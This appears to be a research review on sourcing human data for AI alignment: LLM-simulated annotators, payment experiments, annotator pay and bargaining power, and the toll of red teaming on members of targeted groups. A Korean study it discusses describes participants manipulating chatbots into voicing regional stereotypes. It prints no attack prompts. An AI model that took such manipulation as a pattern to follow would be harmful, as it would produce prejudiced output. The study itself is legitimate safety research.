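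When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models times six measures). The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Political questions gave 48 comparisons, and the counts were 27 for impaired vision, 32 for non-binary people and 15 for white people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers' explanation is that online text seldom records who wrote it, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from sighted people writing about blind people.

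The models also understated the variety within groups, giving less varied answers than humans on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five available positions. Raising the setting that controls randomness did not solve this, because GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers matched human variety in meaning.

The models did better on annotation. When they judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote text more positively, their answers were no closer to the imitators' than to the members'. But identity hardly affected the human answers on these tasks, so there were few group differences for the models to misrepresent. The toxicity test used only three messages, and these results don't show that a model could reproduce the gap that Weidinger and colleagues found on hate speech.

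The problem persists in newer models. Wang, Shan and Ku tested eleven open-weight models. They gave each model eight of a respondent's real answers and had it predict others. Adding the person's demographic record hardly improved individual predictions. When the researchers swapped in a stranger's record, the differences between groups mostly followed the label in the prompt rather than the person. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, and larger models made them too.

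Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well four models predicted individuals' answers. None beat the best simple statistical method trained on human data, and all did much worse than it on cross-cultural values. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the human figure overall, but the error averaged 10 points for subgroups and could reach 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the pattern agrees with the academic work.

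The best case for simulation comes from methods that give the model more than an identity label. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's opinions without any survey answers. For each question, a model chooses which characteristics are likely to matter, and the researchers use public statistics to combine them into groups. The model then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and averages the predictions. Across 28,763 question-country pairs, the predicted spread of answers was 12.8% to 24.5% closer to the real one, depending on the language model, than with an earlier method that used one model per broad community.

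On three of the four models tested, it also beat a method that trains on real survey results. On the fourth, the survey-trained version got the lowest error of any in that comparison, at 0.217 against 0.292. Wu and colleagues got slightly better estimates when they counted every group equally than when they weighted each by its size, which raises doubts about the simulated groups. If the groups' simulated opinions and estimated sizes were accurate, weighting by size should have worked best.

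Simulation may be more useful for reducing the number of people a lab has to ask. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which model-generated answers cut by 25% to 80% the human data needed to estimate which product features buyers value. A similar reduction would help a lab that needs 385 members of a small group, though a result about shoppers may not carry over to judgements of hate speech.

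### Sparing people the work, or leaving them out

Simulation would spare Hawa, a refugee, from reading threats against her own people for pay, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that avoiding distress can be a good reason to use it. But she would also lose the $20 an hour and the chance to decide for herself whether the work is worth doing. A vendor needs her agreement to hire her, but a lab can generate opinions in her name without it.

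*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns that synthetic data can make a dataset look diverse without involving the people it represents, and can let developers bypass consent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compare simulating groups to earlier research in which blindfolded sighted people stood in for blind people. They think speaking for others would still be objectionable even if the models became accurate. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, similarly says of its own polling that AI may get better at imitating the public, but the point of a poll is to ask real people.

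How much it matters that a model replaces annotators depends on how much say they had. A rater who ranked answers by OpenAI's 2022 guidelines had little influence over what the chatbot should value, so a rater replaced by a model mainly loses a wage. The loss is greater when a lab has asked people for their own opinions and intends to act on them. Even if a model could predict those opinions accurately, that would not be a good reason to stop asking.

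A lab also needs real answers from some of Hawa's people to check whether a simulation of them is accurate. It can often use an existing survey for a large group, but it usually has no comparison data for a small one, where errors tend to be largest.

### Which tasks suit which substitute

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate simulated answers separately for each use. The same is true of weighting and old surveys.

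Weighting works for an overall average when the pool already includes a fair number of people from the underrepresented group. A lab with too few raters over 55 could use it if it had recorded their ages and had more than a handful of them. Old surveys can help with broad questions about national values, such as how a chatbot should balance family duty against a career when it advises someone in Japan. They are little help in representing minorities within a country or in judging particular words.

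Simulation is safest for preparatory work, such as testing a questionnaire or drafting attacks on a chatbot, before anyone's judgements are used as data. This work may not require a model to imitate members of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that random personas, with details such as a cat named George, usually produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic identities did.

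None of the three approaches can settle whether the remark about livestock is a threat. The pool includes no one from Hawa's people whose answers could be weighted, no one has interviewed them, and a model can learn little about them because they have written little online. The lab has to ask some of them, though a model could first pick out the fifty replies that most need their judgement.

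## Experiments on payment and on the strain of red teaming

A lab that asks Hawa's people to judge the remark about livestock has to decide how much to pay them and how much hateful text to ask them to read. Most of the experiments on payment involved medical patients or students. There is much less evidence on how red teaming affects the people who do it.

### Two trials of real payments

The worry that money makes people careless about risk long rested on conjecture and surveys about hypothetical studies. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested it on patients who were deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One trial compared ways of helping people with depression stop smoking, and the other encouraged hospital patients to walk. The researchers randomly varied how much money they offered each patient to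 join.

| | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking trial (654 patients) | 22% joined | 36% joined for $200 | 47% joined for $500 |
| Walking trial (642 patients) | 45% joined | 48% joined for $100 | 43% joined for $300 |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no detectable difference in the walking trial.

Halpern and colleagues then looked for two kinds of harm. They counted an inducement as undue if money made patients less responsive to the risks they saw, and as unjust if it raised enrolment more among poorer patients. Both tests use odds, which are the chance of joining divided by the chance of not joining. Simplified to two levels of risk and two of payment, the test for undue inducement is

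ratio = (odds if risk seems high ÷ odds if risk seems low, with payment) / (odds if risk seems high ÷ odds if risk seems low, without payment)

A ratio of 1 means that risk puts people off equally whether or not they are paid. Halpern and colleagues decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the upper confidence limit was below 2. The limit was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. For income, the corresponding limits were 1.21 and 1.26. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long patients spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the trial, or how coerced they felt.

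Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) point out in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?* that the threshold of 2 is a moral choice. If 40% of unpaid patients join when the risk seems low and 25% when it seems high, while 40% of paid patients join either way, the ratio is exactly 2 and the payment counts as undue. If 26% of the unpaid patients join when the risk seems high instead, the ratio is 1.9 and the payment is acceptable. Physician's Weekly quotes Halpern and colleagues as saying that thresholds as low as 1.6 and 1.8 would have given the same answer on undue inducement. This is puzzling, because upper limits of 1.15 and 0.99 seem to pass much stricter tests.

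The smoking trial is better evidence on whether money makes people ignore risk, because nearly half of its patients thought it carried some risk. Fewer than 10% of patients in the walking trial thought the same. That is at most 64 people across three payment levels, which is very few for answering the question. Neither trial was especially dangerous, and Halpern and colleagues recommend looser limits on payment only for low-risk research.

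### Whom the money brings in

Halpern and colleagues would have considered it a problem if the payments had mainly attracted poorer patients. But a researcher whose sample has too few poor people would offer payments in order to attract more of them.

For *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (2024), Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues sent blood-sampling kits to 882 random addresses in Chicago during the COVID-19 pandemic. They offered each household nothing, $100 or $500 for returning a sample. Participants would not learn their own results, so they had little to gain besides the money. The table shows the percentage of households that took part.

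| Neighbourhood | $0 | $100 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority white | 8.9% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| Majority non-white | 4.4% | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| Lower poverty | 9.7% | 23.7% | 31.6% |
| Higher poverty | 2.2% | 9.1% | 27.3% |

The $100 offer widened both gaps, and the $500 offer nearly closed them. Only about 39 households took part at $500, so the researchers could have missed a moderate imbalance. But those households lived in neighbourhoods that were on average 62.3% non-white, compared with 63.5% for everyone invited. Dutz and colleagues advise caution about the samples from the lower payments even after reweighting them by neighbourhood race and poverty.

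These results raise a problem for the €100 limit on incentives that Al and colleagues suggest. That limit would have kept payments in the Chicago study near the level at which poor and non-white neighbourhoods lagged furthest behind.

The smoking trial shows a similar pattern by race. *Behavioral Economics to Transform Trial Enrollment Representativeness* (Drakes and Maitra, 2023) gives figures that appear to come from this trial. With no payment, 17% of Black patients and 30% of white patients joined. At $200 the rate was 36% for both groups, and at $500 the rates were 46% and 49%, respectively. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Halpern and colleagues' data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and also found smaller gaps between Black and white patients when researchers offered money.

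Smaller sums have had mixed effects. *Impact of Financial Incentives on Electronic Health Record–Driven Recruitment of Underrepresented Communities* (Fiala, 2026) describes a trial that invited 1,200 cancer patients to take part in a fictitious survey and offered a third of them $20. Among white patients, 18% expressed interest without the offer and 19% with it, compared with 7% and 13% of patients from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = .12), and the trial was not designed to detect it.

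A much larger experiment involved about 45,000 patients of a Californian health system that mainly serves people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to the USC Schaeffer Institute's *Impact of Financial Incentives in Diverse Recruitment*, a $25 gift card raised enrolment in an Alzheimer's research registry by 40%. White people, men and Medicaid patients responded most strongly. A small payment can therefore bring in more poor people without correcting a racial gap.

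### Choices that people regret

People can judge risks fairly well and still agree to something they later regret. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Some of the students could first choose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The higher payment made them more likely to choose the encouraging video, which 81% chose at $3 and 89% at $30.

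The students decided whether to accept, then had to look at the insects, touch them, and name the lowest payment they would now take. If someone had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45, Ambuehl counted a loss of $15. About a fifth of decisions at $3 led to a loss, compared with just under a tenth at $30. In a second analysis, which allowed for the possibility that the offer might have influenced the later prices, the higher payment increased both losses and gains. Even then, no way of weighing losses against gains justified banning the offer at $30 but permitting it at $3.

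*Who Opts In?* (Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, 2022) gives more reason for concern. The researchers paid people to accept a gamble that would either cost them nothing or lose them more than the payment. Participants could work out which by checking how many sums in a list were correct, with no time limit. Raising the payment fivefold increased participation by just under 15 percentage points when the list had 25 sums, but by more than 45 points when it had 100 and took more work to check. Higher payments also disproportionately attracted people who found the checking hard, and people who did worst on the cognitive tasks were more likely to be disappointed.

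Something similar could happen if a vendor describes red teaming in a long English document that recruits have to read on a phone. Paying less would weaken the temptation but leave the job just as hard to understand. The vendor could instead write a short description in the recruits' own language and offer to show them a few typical replies before they decide.

### From patients to people who need the income

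These experiments provide little evidence that good pay makes people blind to risk, but they are less informative about annotators who live on what they earn. The patients were considering a one-off payment, whereas Hawa would earn $800 for a 40-hour week at $20 an hour, more than 50 times the $15 a week she earned from labelling photographs. None of the experiments tested an offer that could change someone's life so much.

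Low pay may also select different people in the Chicago study than in annotation work. In Chicago, households that returned a kit without being paid tended to live in richer neighbourhoods, perhaps because they were more interested in the research or had more free time. Hardly anyone does routine annotation for free, so a low rate would tend to leave a pool of poorer people.

Bioethics Today's open letter *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* makes a similar distinction. It argues that capping payment shifts the burdens of research "down the socioeconomic ladder", but that in trials with patients, paying too little may keep underrepresented groups out. Annotators are probably more like healthy people who join drug trials for money than like patients. If so, raising a very low rate would make the pool of annotators less poor on average, though it might still bring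 in groups that were missing before.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who fully understand a job, don't want to do it, and take it because they need the money. Al and colleagues acknowledge that empirical research on this is lacking. Halpern and colleagues' patients felt no more coerced when the payment was higher, but they were not choosing between joining a trial and having no income. A lab could investigate this by letting annotators choose between red teaming and labelling photos at the same hourly rate. If most of its red teamers switched to labelling photos, the lab would have good reason to think that money had been overcoming their reluctance.

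### Red teaming by the targets of a stereotype

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how red teaming affected 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities. Many South Koreans look down on universities outside the Seoul area and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word. The stigma can affect people's chances of getting a job or finding a partner. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini express this prejudice.

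The researchers took far more care than a typical vendor would. Their recruitment notice warned that the study might involve offensive content about applicants' education. All 117 applicants answered a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven whose answers suggested a higher risk of reliving a trauma, and gave them information about counselling. Before each session, a researcher explained the consent form aloud and asked the participant to confirm their agreement.

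Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end the session. After the red teaming, participants had a break with a guided breathing video. The researchers then interviewed them, told them discomfort was a natural response, and gave them details of free counselling. The whole session took 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38. One person asked to finish ten minutes early and was still paid in full. If Hawa did the same in a job that paid $20 an hour, she would lose $3.33, more than a fifth of what she used to earn in a week. Guaranteed pay makes the right to stop much more useful to someone short of money.

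### Distress, pride and a sense of purpose

Participants answered the same psychological questions just before and just after the red teaming. Kim and colleagues report most of the changes as Cohen's *d*, which in a before-and-after comparison like this one is

d = average change / standard deviation of the individual changes

The last two values of *d* in the table follow from the study's published test statistics.

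| Measure | Direction of change | Size of change (*d*) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Up | 1.08 | below .001 |
| Negative emotions | Up | 1.00 | below .001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Up | 0.71 | .005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Down | 0.47 | .049 |
| Individual self-esteem | Slightly down | 0.27 | .241 |
| Positive emotions | Almost none | 0.08 | .708 |

The increases in distress and negative emotions are large by the usual conventions, but this kind of *d* mostly reflects how consistent a change was, so it doesn't measure how upset people became. On the study's distress scale from 0 to 100, an average rise of 11 points with a standard deviation of 10 gives the same *d* as a rise of 33 with a standard deviation of 30.

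Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. Others felt ashamed and drained, or worried about their future. Several participants treated the chatbot's answers as a summary of what people privately think, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

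Even so, 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most spoke positively of the experience. They rarely had a safe place to talk about this prejudice, and they enjoyed discovering how easily they could manipulate a chatbot. Many felt they were protecting other people from regional universities and had become more critical users of AI. Kim and colleagues describe this as a sense of agency and empowerment.

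Participants succeeded at the task by getting the chatbot to insult them, so they were often both proud of a successful attack and hurt by it. When the chatbot refused to be prejudiced, some were disappointed but also comforted. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good replies as achievements too, which would also give developers examples of replies that the group finds helpful. Paying a bonus for each successful attack would instead reward participants for provoking more insults.

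A sense of purpose can also make people accept more harm. One participant described the experience as hurtful but thought "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. Kim and colleagues recommend telling recruits about the benefits as well as the risks. This is fair if the benefits are real, but a vendor could easily use talk of empowerment to persuade people to do distressing work for poor pay. The vendor should at least tell recruits whether anyone will use their findings to change the model.

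### How much the Korean study can establish

The study had no control group, so Kim and colleagues can't tell how much of the distress came from attacks on the participants' own identity. People might also feel worse after 45 minutes of provoking insults about strangers, or after any difficult task, and participants rated the effort of this one at 8.4 out of 10. A better test would randomly assign people from regional universities to red-team for prejudice against either their own group or another one. Having people from Seoul universities do the same tasks would help show whether insiders found faults that outsiders missed. The participants believed their experience helped them, but Weidinger and colleagues found no clear advantage for group members as attackers.

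The evidence is weaker for self-esteem than for distress. The decline in collective self-esteem would not have been significant if the researchers had adjusted for testing six measures. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their individual self-esteem by turning their pain into something useful. This is possible, but individual self-esteem may also have fallen by too little for the study to detect reliably. With 20 participants, it could reliably detect only changes of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

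Participants answered the second set of questions before the break and the debriefing, and nobody surveyed them again on a later day. The study therefore can't show how long their distress lasted, or whether the breathing video or the debriefing helped. It also doesn't show that doing this work full-time would be safe. Kim and colleagues cite research on content moderators, some of whom developed symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder after repeatedly viewing child abuse material.

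### Screening as protection and exclusion

The trauma questionnaire was a sensible precaution, since nobody could be sure the other safeguards would work. But it removed people who might have known the most about the harm the prejudice can do.

In South Korea, excluding seven applicants probably made little difference to the results. They were only 6% of the total, so even if their judgements differed from everyone else's by 30 percentage points, leaving them out would shift the average by less than two points. The researchers had 110 other applicants for 20 places.

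Hawa's camp would be very different. The Korean researchers excluded anyone who reported even one of a set of symptoms that included disturbed sleep, emotional numbness and being constantly on guard. Many people who had fled from soldiers would fail that test. Suppose 60% of the camp would fail it, and 80% of those people would recognise the livestock remark as a threat, compared with 50% of the others. The true share for the camp would be 68%, but a lab that applied the test to everyone would get 50%, and weighting couldn't correct the error.

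Screening also misses people. All five participants who reacted badly had passed the trauma questionnaire, and one had reported no discomfort about the stereotype beforehand. Participants who were less satisfied with their university tended to become more distressed, but excluding people on that basis would silence those the stigma had affected most.

National research rules differ on whether to favour protection or inclusion. *Vulnerability in procedural ethics* compares 44 national guidelines and finds that 19 countries address the question. Eight of them, including Kenya and Nepal, allow researchers to include vulnerable groups only when there is no alternative. Four require equal opportunities to take part, and seven do both. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a review of policy documents, finds more support for inclusion. Only two documents mention excluding vulnerable people, and seven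 require researchers to justify any exclusion.

When the work is a source of income, screening also gives poor applicants a reason to hide symptoms such as nightmares. Al and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger payments do not increase deception in medical studies, but they want more evidence. They prefer to guard against deception by using criteria that researchers can verify objectively, but researchers cannot verify whether an applicant has nightmares. Applicants also have to disclose private matters before they know whether they will get the work. Kim and colleagues asked all 117 of their applicants to describe how the stereotype had hurt them, and 97 of them never took part.

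A lab could keep the questionnaire but use it to decide which work to offer instead of whom to reject. People with symptoms of trauma could skip the red teaming and instead judge a few replies with a counsellor present, or explain in an interview what makes a remark threatening, without reading any new abuse. The lab would need to pay everyone for their time on the questionnaire and offer the same hourly rate for the gentler work. Hawa could then say she sleeps badly and still keep the income, and the lab would still hear what she thinks about the livestock remark.

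## What pay data and workers' accounts show about the power to refuse or bargain

Unless the vendor offered Hawa gentler work at the same rate without being asked, she would have to turn down the red teaming or bargain for better terms. Whether she could do either would depend on how easily the vendor could replace her and how else she could earn money. Economists have measured requesters' power over pay on one large platform, but most of the evidence on workers' power to refuse comes from annotators' own accounts.

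### Measuring requesters' power over pay

Monopsony power is an employer's power to set low wages because workers have few other employers to choose from. Economists measure it by the elasticity of labour supply, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when one employer raises its pay by 1%. The elasticity is high when workers can easily go elsewhere, because even a small pay cut drives many of them away. If it is low, an employer can pay much less and lose very few workers.

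Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated this elasticity for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where requesters post small tasks at fixed prices. They reanalysed five experiments that had randomly varied the pay. In three of these, researchers first posted a simple job and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about more work. They then split those who said yes into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different price. No group could see what the others would earn.

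In one experiment in the 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues, the task was to sort a product review as positive or negative. Of the 600 workers in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. In another experiment, 52% agreed to think up uses for a brick without pay, 58% for 5 cents and 69% for 25 cents. Pooling the paper's three experiments gives an elasticity of 0.06.

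The other two experiments offered extra work to people who had already started a task, and the weighted average across all five was 0.14. The researchers also looked at how quickly more than 600,000 batches of real tasks filled at different prices, and got 0.08. Suresh Naidu, one of the researchers, explains in *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (Good Authority, 2018) that a 10% raise brings in only 1.4% more workers, while in a competitive market it might double or triple the number of workers.

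From the elasticity, one can work out what a purely self-interested requester would pay. Suppose an hour's work is worth *v* to the requester, the wage is *w*, and the elasticity is ε (epsilon). Raising the wage by 1% costs the requester 1% of *w* for every hour it was already buying. It also brings in ε% more hours, each of which earns the requester *v* − *w*. The best wage for the requester is the one where the cost and the gain balance, so that *w* = ε(*v* − *w*), which gives

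w = v × ε / (1 + ε)

The worker gets 9% of the value of their work if the elasticity is 0.1, and 67% if it is 2. If an hour of Hawa's red teaming is worth $25 to the lab, she would get $2.27 in the first case and $16.67 in the second. In a working paper, Dube and colleagues combine the elasticities for starting a task and for continuing with it, and conclude that MTurk workers get less than 20% of the value they produce.

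These percentages assume that requesters use all their power, and nobody measured what the tasks were worth to them. The formula also assumes that a requester pays everyone the same rate, that the elasticity doesn't change with the rate, and that the work is urgent. In their appendix, Dube and colleagues show that a patient requester would pay even less, because it loses little when a worker turns down a task today that somebody else might take tomorrow.

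Estimates also depend heavily on the method used. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines reviews of research on many labour markets, reports that one common method gives a median elasticity of around 14. At that level, workers would get 93% of the value they produce. Researchers also tend to leave negative elasticities unpublished because these make little theoretical sense, which probably makes labour markets look more competitive than they are.

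### Low pay and lack of choice

A low elasticity can have causes other than desperation. About half of the people in the brick experiment agreed to do the task for nothing, which suggests they were curious or enjoyed it. Naidu says some workers simply like certain tasks. Others struggle to find the better-paid ones because they can't sort tasks on the site by real hourly pay. But hobbyists don't fully explain the low elasticity, since it was still only about 0.1 to 0.2 among people who spent more than ten hours on MTurk and worked there mainly for money.

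The experiments are therefore better evidence about bargaining than about refusing. Workers on MTurk could skip any task, but they had no real way to negotiate the pay. This applied to American graduates as much as to anyone else, so part of the workers' weak bargaining position comes from how the platform works rather than from who they are.

The data are also from 2017 or earlier, and cover small tasks that anyone could pick up. Labs now get much of their alignment data through vendors, whose annotators may know even less about who is buying the data. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, mapped 30 intermediaries that supply data work and linked Google and Microsoft to 15 each. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. An annotator who switches vendors may therefore end up working for the same client.

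### What annotators earn

The best-known figures on hourly pay, now dated, come from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work. The earnings estimates also depended on how the researchers counted unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that a requester then rejected.

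Unpaid time is still a problem. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $11.76 an hour.

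Fairwork (2025), a research project run from Oxford and Berlin, gave 16 online work platforms scores out of 10. Prolific got 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2 and MTurk 0. Fairwork found sufficient evidence for only four platforms that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage, and none of the four specialises in data labelling. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum wage policy but couldn't be awarded the point for it, because it hadn't met the more basic requirement of paying on time for all completed work.

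A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked evidence, and a company can gain points by rewriting its policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, went from 1 to 8 largely by revising its terms, and Fairwork warns that somebody still has to check whether workers benefit. The annotation company Sama went from 0 to 5 in 2023 after supplying more evidence and making 24 changes, according to a follow-up on Sama's Kenyan and Ugandan sites (Fairwork, 2025). Fairwork (2026) found in its newest evaluation that workers at Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with a mostly Ukrainian workforce, earned less than estimates of a living wage even after the company made 15 changes.

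The closest real counterpart to Hawa's vendor is Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) report that it raised its minimum rate in March 2025 from €4 to €5 an hour, a rate above the living wage in every country where it operates. Clients must agree not to show workers violent or overtly sexual images unless the workers explicitly consent. A company can evidently hire people with few options and still pay them more than the least they would accept.

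When Humans in the Loop asked workers what they had received, it found that bank fees, currency conversion and taxes could take up to 40% of their expected earnings in some places. At €5 an hour, that would leave €3. The company now limits its partners' deductions for such fees to 10%. It made this and other changes during Fairwork's evaluation, which drew on company documents, 19 survey responses and six interviews. The workers remain freelancers without paid leave, so a good hourly rate doesn't guarantee a steady income.

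### Why scarcity can fail to raise the price

Hawa knows things that hardly any other annotator knows, so one might expect her to be paid well, as some people with scarce knowledge are. OpenAI paid Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student, $100 an hour to write difficult questions that tested ChatGPT's logic, according to Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024). Robertson had read that some contractors elsewhere were getting $1 to $2.

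An annotator's scarce knowledge makes an hour of their work more valuable to the lab, but their alternatives determine how much of the extra value they keep. Suppose a lab can recruit Hawa's people either in the camp or among those who have settled abroad and found jobs. The table applies the monopsony formula, with an invented elasticity for each place.

| Where the annotator lives | Elasticity | Pay if an hour is worth $25 | Pay if an hour is worth $50 |
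|---|---|---|---|
| In the camp | 0.1 | $2.27 | $4.55 |
| Settled abroad | 2 | $16.67 | $33.33 |

Doubling the value of the work adds nearly $17 an hour to pay abroad and just over $2 in the camp. The lab can pay such different rates only if it can keep the two groups apart. This isn't difficult, since even early MTurk let requesters restrict tasks by country. Vendors can also connect a lab directly with people who have few alternatives, as with prison data labelling in Finland. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing companies, 19 of which advertised that they gave work to disadvantaged groups, such as women, refugees and disabled people.

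The number of people the lab needs also affects pay. If it wants 20 raters and 200 people in the camp qualify, Hawa is easy to replace, even though her knowledge may be rare worldwide. If it wants 385, it also has to recruit abroad. A single rate high enough to attract people with jobs would then raise pay in the camp too. Recruiting a broader sample could therefore improve both the data and the workers' terms, provided that the lab pays everyone the same.

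In Privacy International's figures, expert Finnish speakers got about four times as much as expert Bulgarian writers. Both languages have only a few million speakers, so the gap probably has more to do with what else people can earn in each country than with how rare the languages are. These figures can't prove that, though. A proper test would compare pay for rare and common languages among people with similar local wages, and nobody seems to have published one.

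Low pay can also damage the data. Dube and colleagues cite an argument that monopsony may leave machine-learning researchers with samples that are too small and poor in quality, because some people who would take part at a fair price stay away. But this effect would be modest with an elasticity of 0.1. Raising the rate in the camp from $2.27 to $20 would attract only about 24% more people, and a lab with a fixed budget would get far fewer hours of work.

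### Turning down a task

Platform rules formally allow many annotators to refuse work. Fairwork's criteria for fair contracts include letting workers decline tasks without damage to their standing, and six of the 16 platforms, including Prolific, met them. Remotasks has added a policy against punishing people who decline. Such rules would protect Hawa from losing her photographs as a penalty, but they don't provide her with other work.

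Fairwork tells the story of Alejandra (not her real name), a Peruvian graduate who worked six to nine hours a day on Appen. She aimed to make $10 to $15 a day, or roughly $1.10 to $2.50 an hour, but some days she made $1 to $3. Tasks went to whoever claimed them first, so she checked her phone constantly and sometimes worked past 2 a.m. Appen also required unpaid training and qualification tests. She could ignore any task, but another worker might claim it before she came back.

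Distressing work can be the best-paid work available to annotators who depend on the income. Robertson's group at Stanford spoke to Turkopticon, an organisation run by MTurk workers, and heard about someone who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without having agreed to it. Robertson says that annotators in this position "often don't feel they have the choice to pick another project".

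The Data Workers' Inquiry has published research by 19 data workers, who investigated conditions with colleagues in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. One of them, Roukaya al-Hammada, wrote about Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. Her title, "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks", describes well a consent that depends on having no alternative.

Annotators also have trouble bargaining when a company can easily recruit more. One worker, Ephantus, told the Pulitzer Center that most recruits at the annotation company Mindrift got nothing for their first month's work. Ephantus said that perhaps ten in a hundred stayed, and workers then had to recruit another hundred. Mindrift confirmed that it has a referral programme, which it described as one of several ways it finds skilled contributors.

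### Secrecy agreements and closed accounts

Some non-disclosure agreements cover far more than unreleased models, which requesters may have good reasons to keep secret. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a worker whose agreement stopped her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did. She reviewed graphic content every day but had to say she worked in a call centre, which made the counselling useless. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, draws on existing research and consultations in Asia and Africa. It finds that such agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harm.

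Secrecy also makes it harder for annotators to bargain, because if they can't discuss their work, they will struggle to compare rates or warn each other about bad clients. It also weakens the public evidence. Fuentes, a data worker, told AFP (2025) that an employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but her agreement kept her from naming the company, so readers can't check her account and the company can't respond to it.

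Losing an account can be worse than losing a task. In March 2024, Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries, according to Mophat Okinyi's report for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Kenyan annotators told AFP that they lost access suddenly and never received pay they were owed. Remotasks's parent company acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya. Because this was a mass withdrawal, the annotators' individual conduct probably had little to do with it.

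Individual account closures can be harder to understand. Alejandra says she found her account closed one day in September 2024, the day after she earned $30, the most the platform allowed. Her accuracy was between 90% and 95%. Four months later, she still didn't know why it was closed. Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, and 40% didn't know of any way to appeal.

Unexplained account closures can make a right to refuse nearly useless. If an annotator turns down a red-teaming job and loses her account a week later, she can't tell whether the vendor was punishing her or had run out of work. Other annotators who hear about it may not risk refusing, even if the vendor never meant to threaten anyone.

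### Steering red teaming towards women and juniors

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Most participants worked for technology companies or universities, so they were probably better placed to refuse or bargain than most platform annotators.

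People with little authority often did the red teaming. One team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one participant said red teamers had to take responsibility for their own mental health.

A woman who tested AI systems for an e-commerce company said that checking AI-generated pornography had become women's work. Most of the team had been men at first. As men complained of discomfort, they left or managers moved them to other duties. Managers replaced them with women, whom they regarded as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

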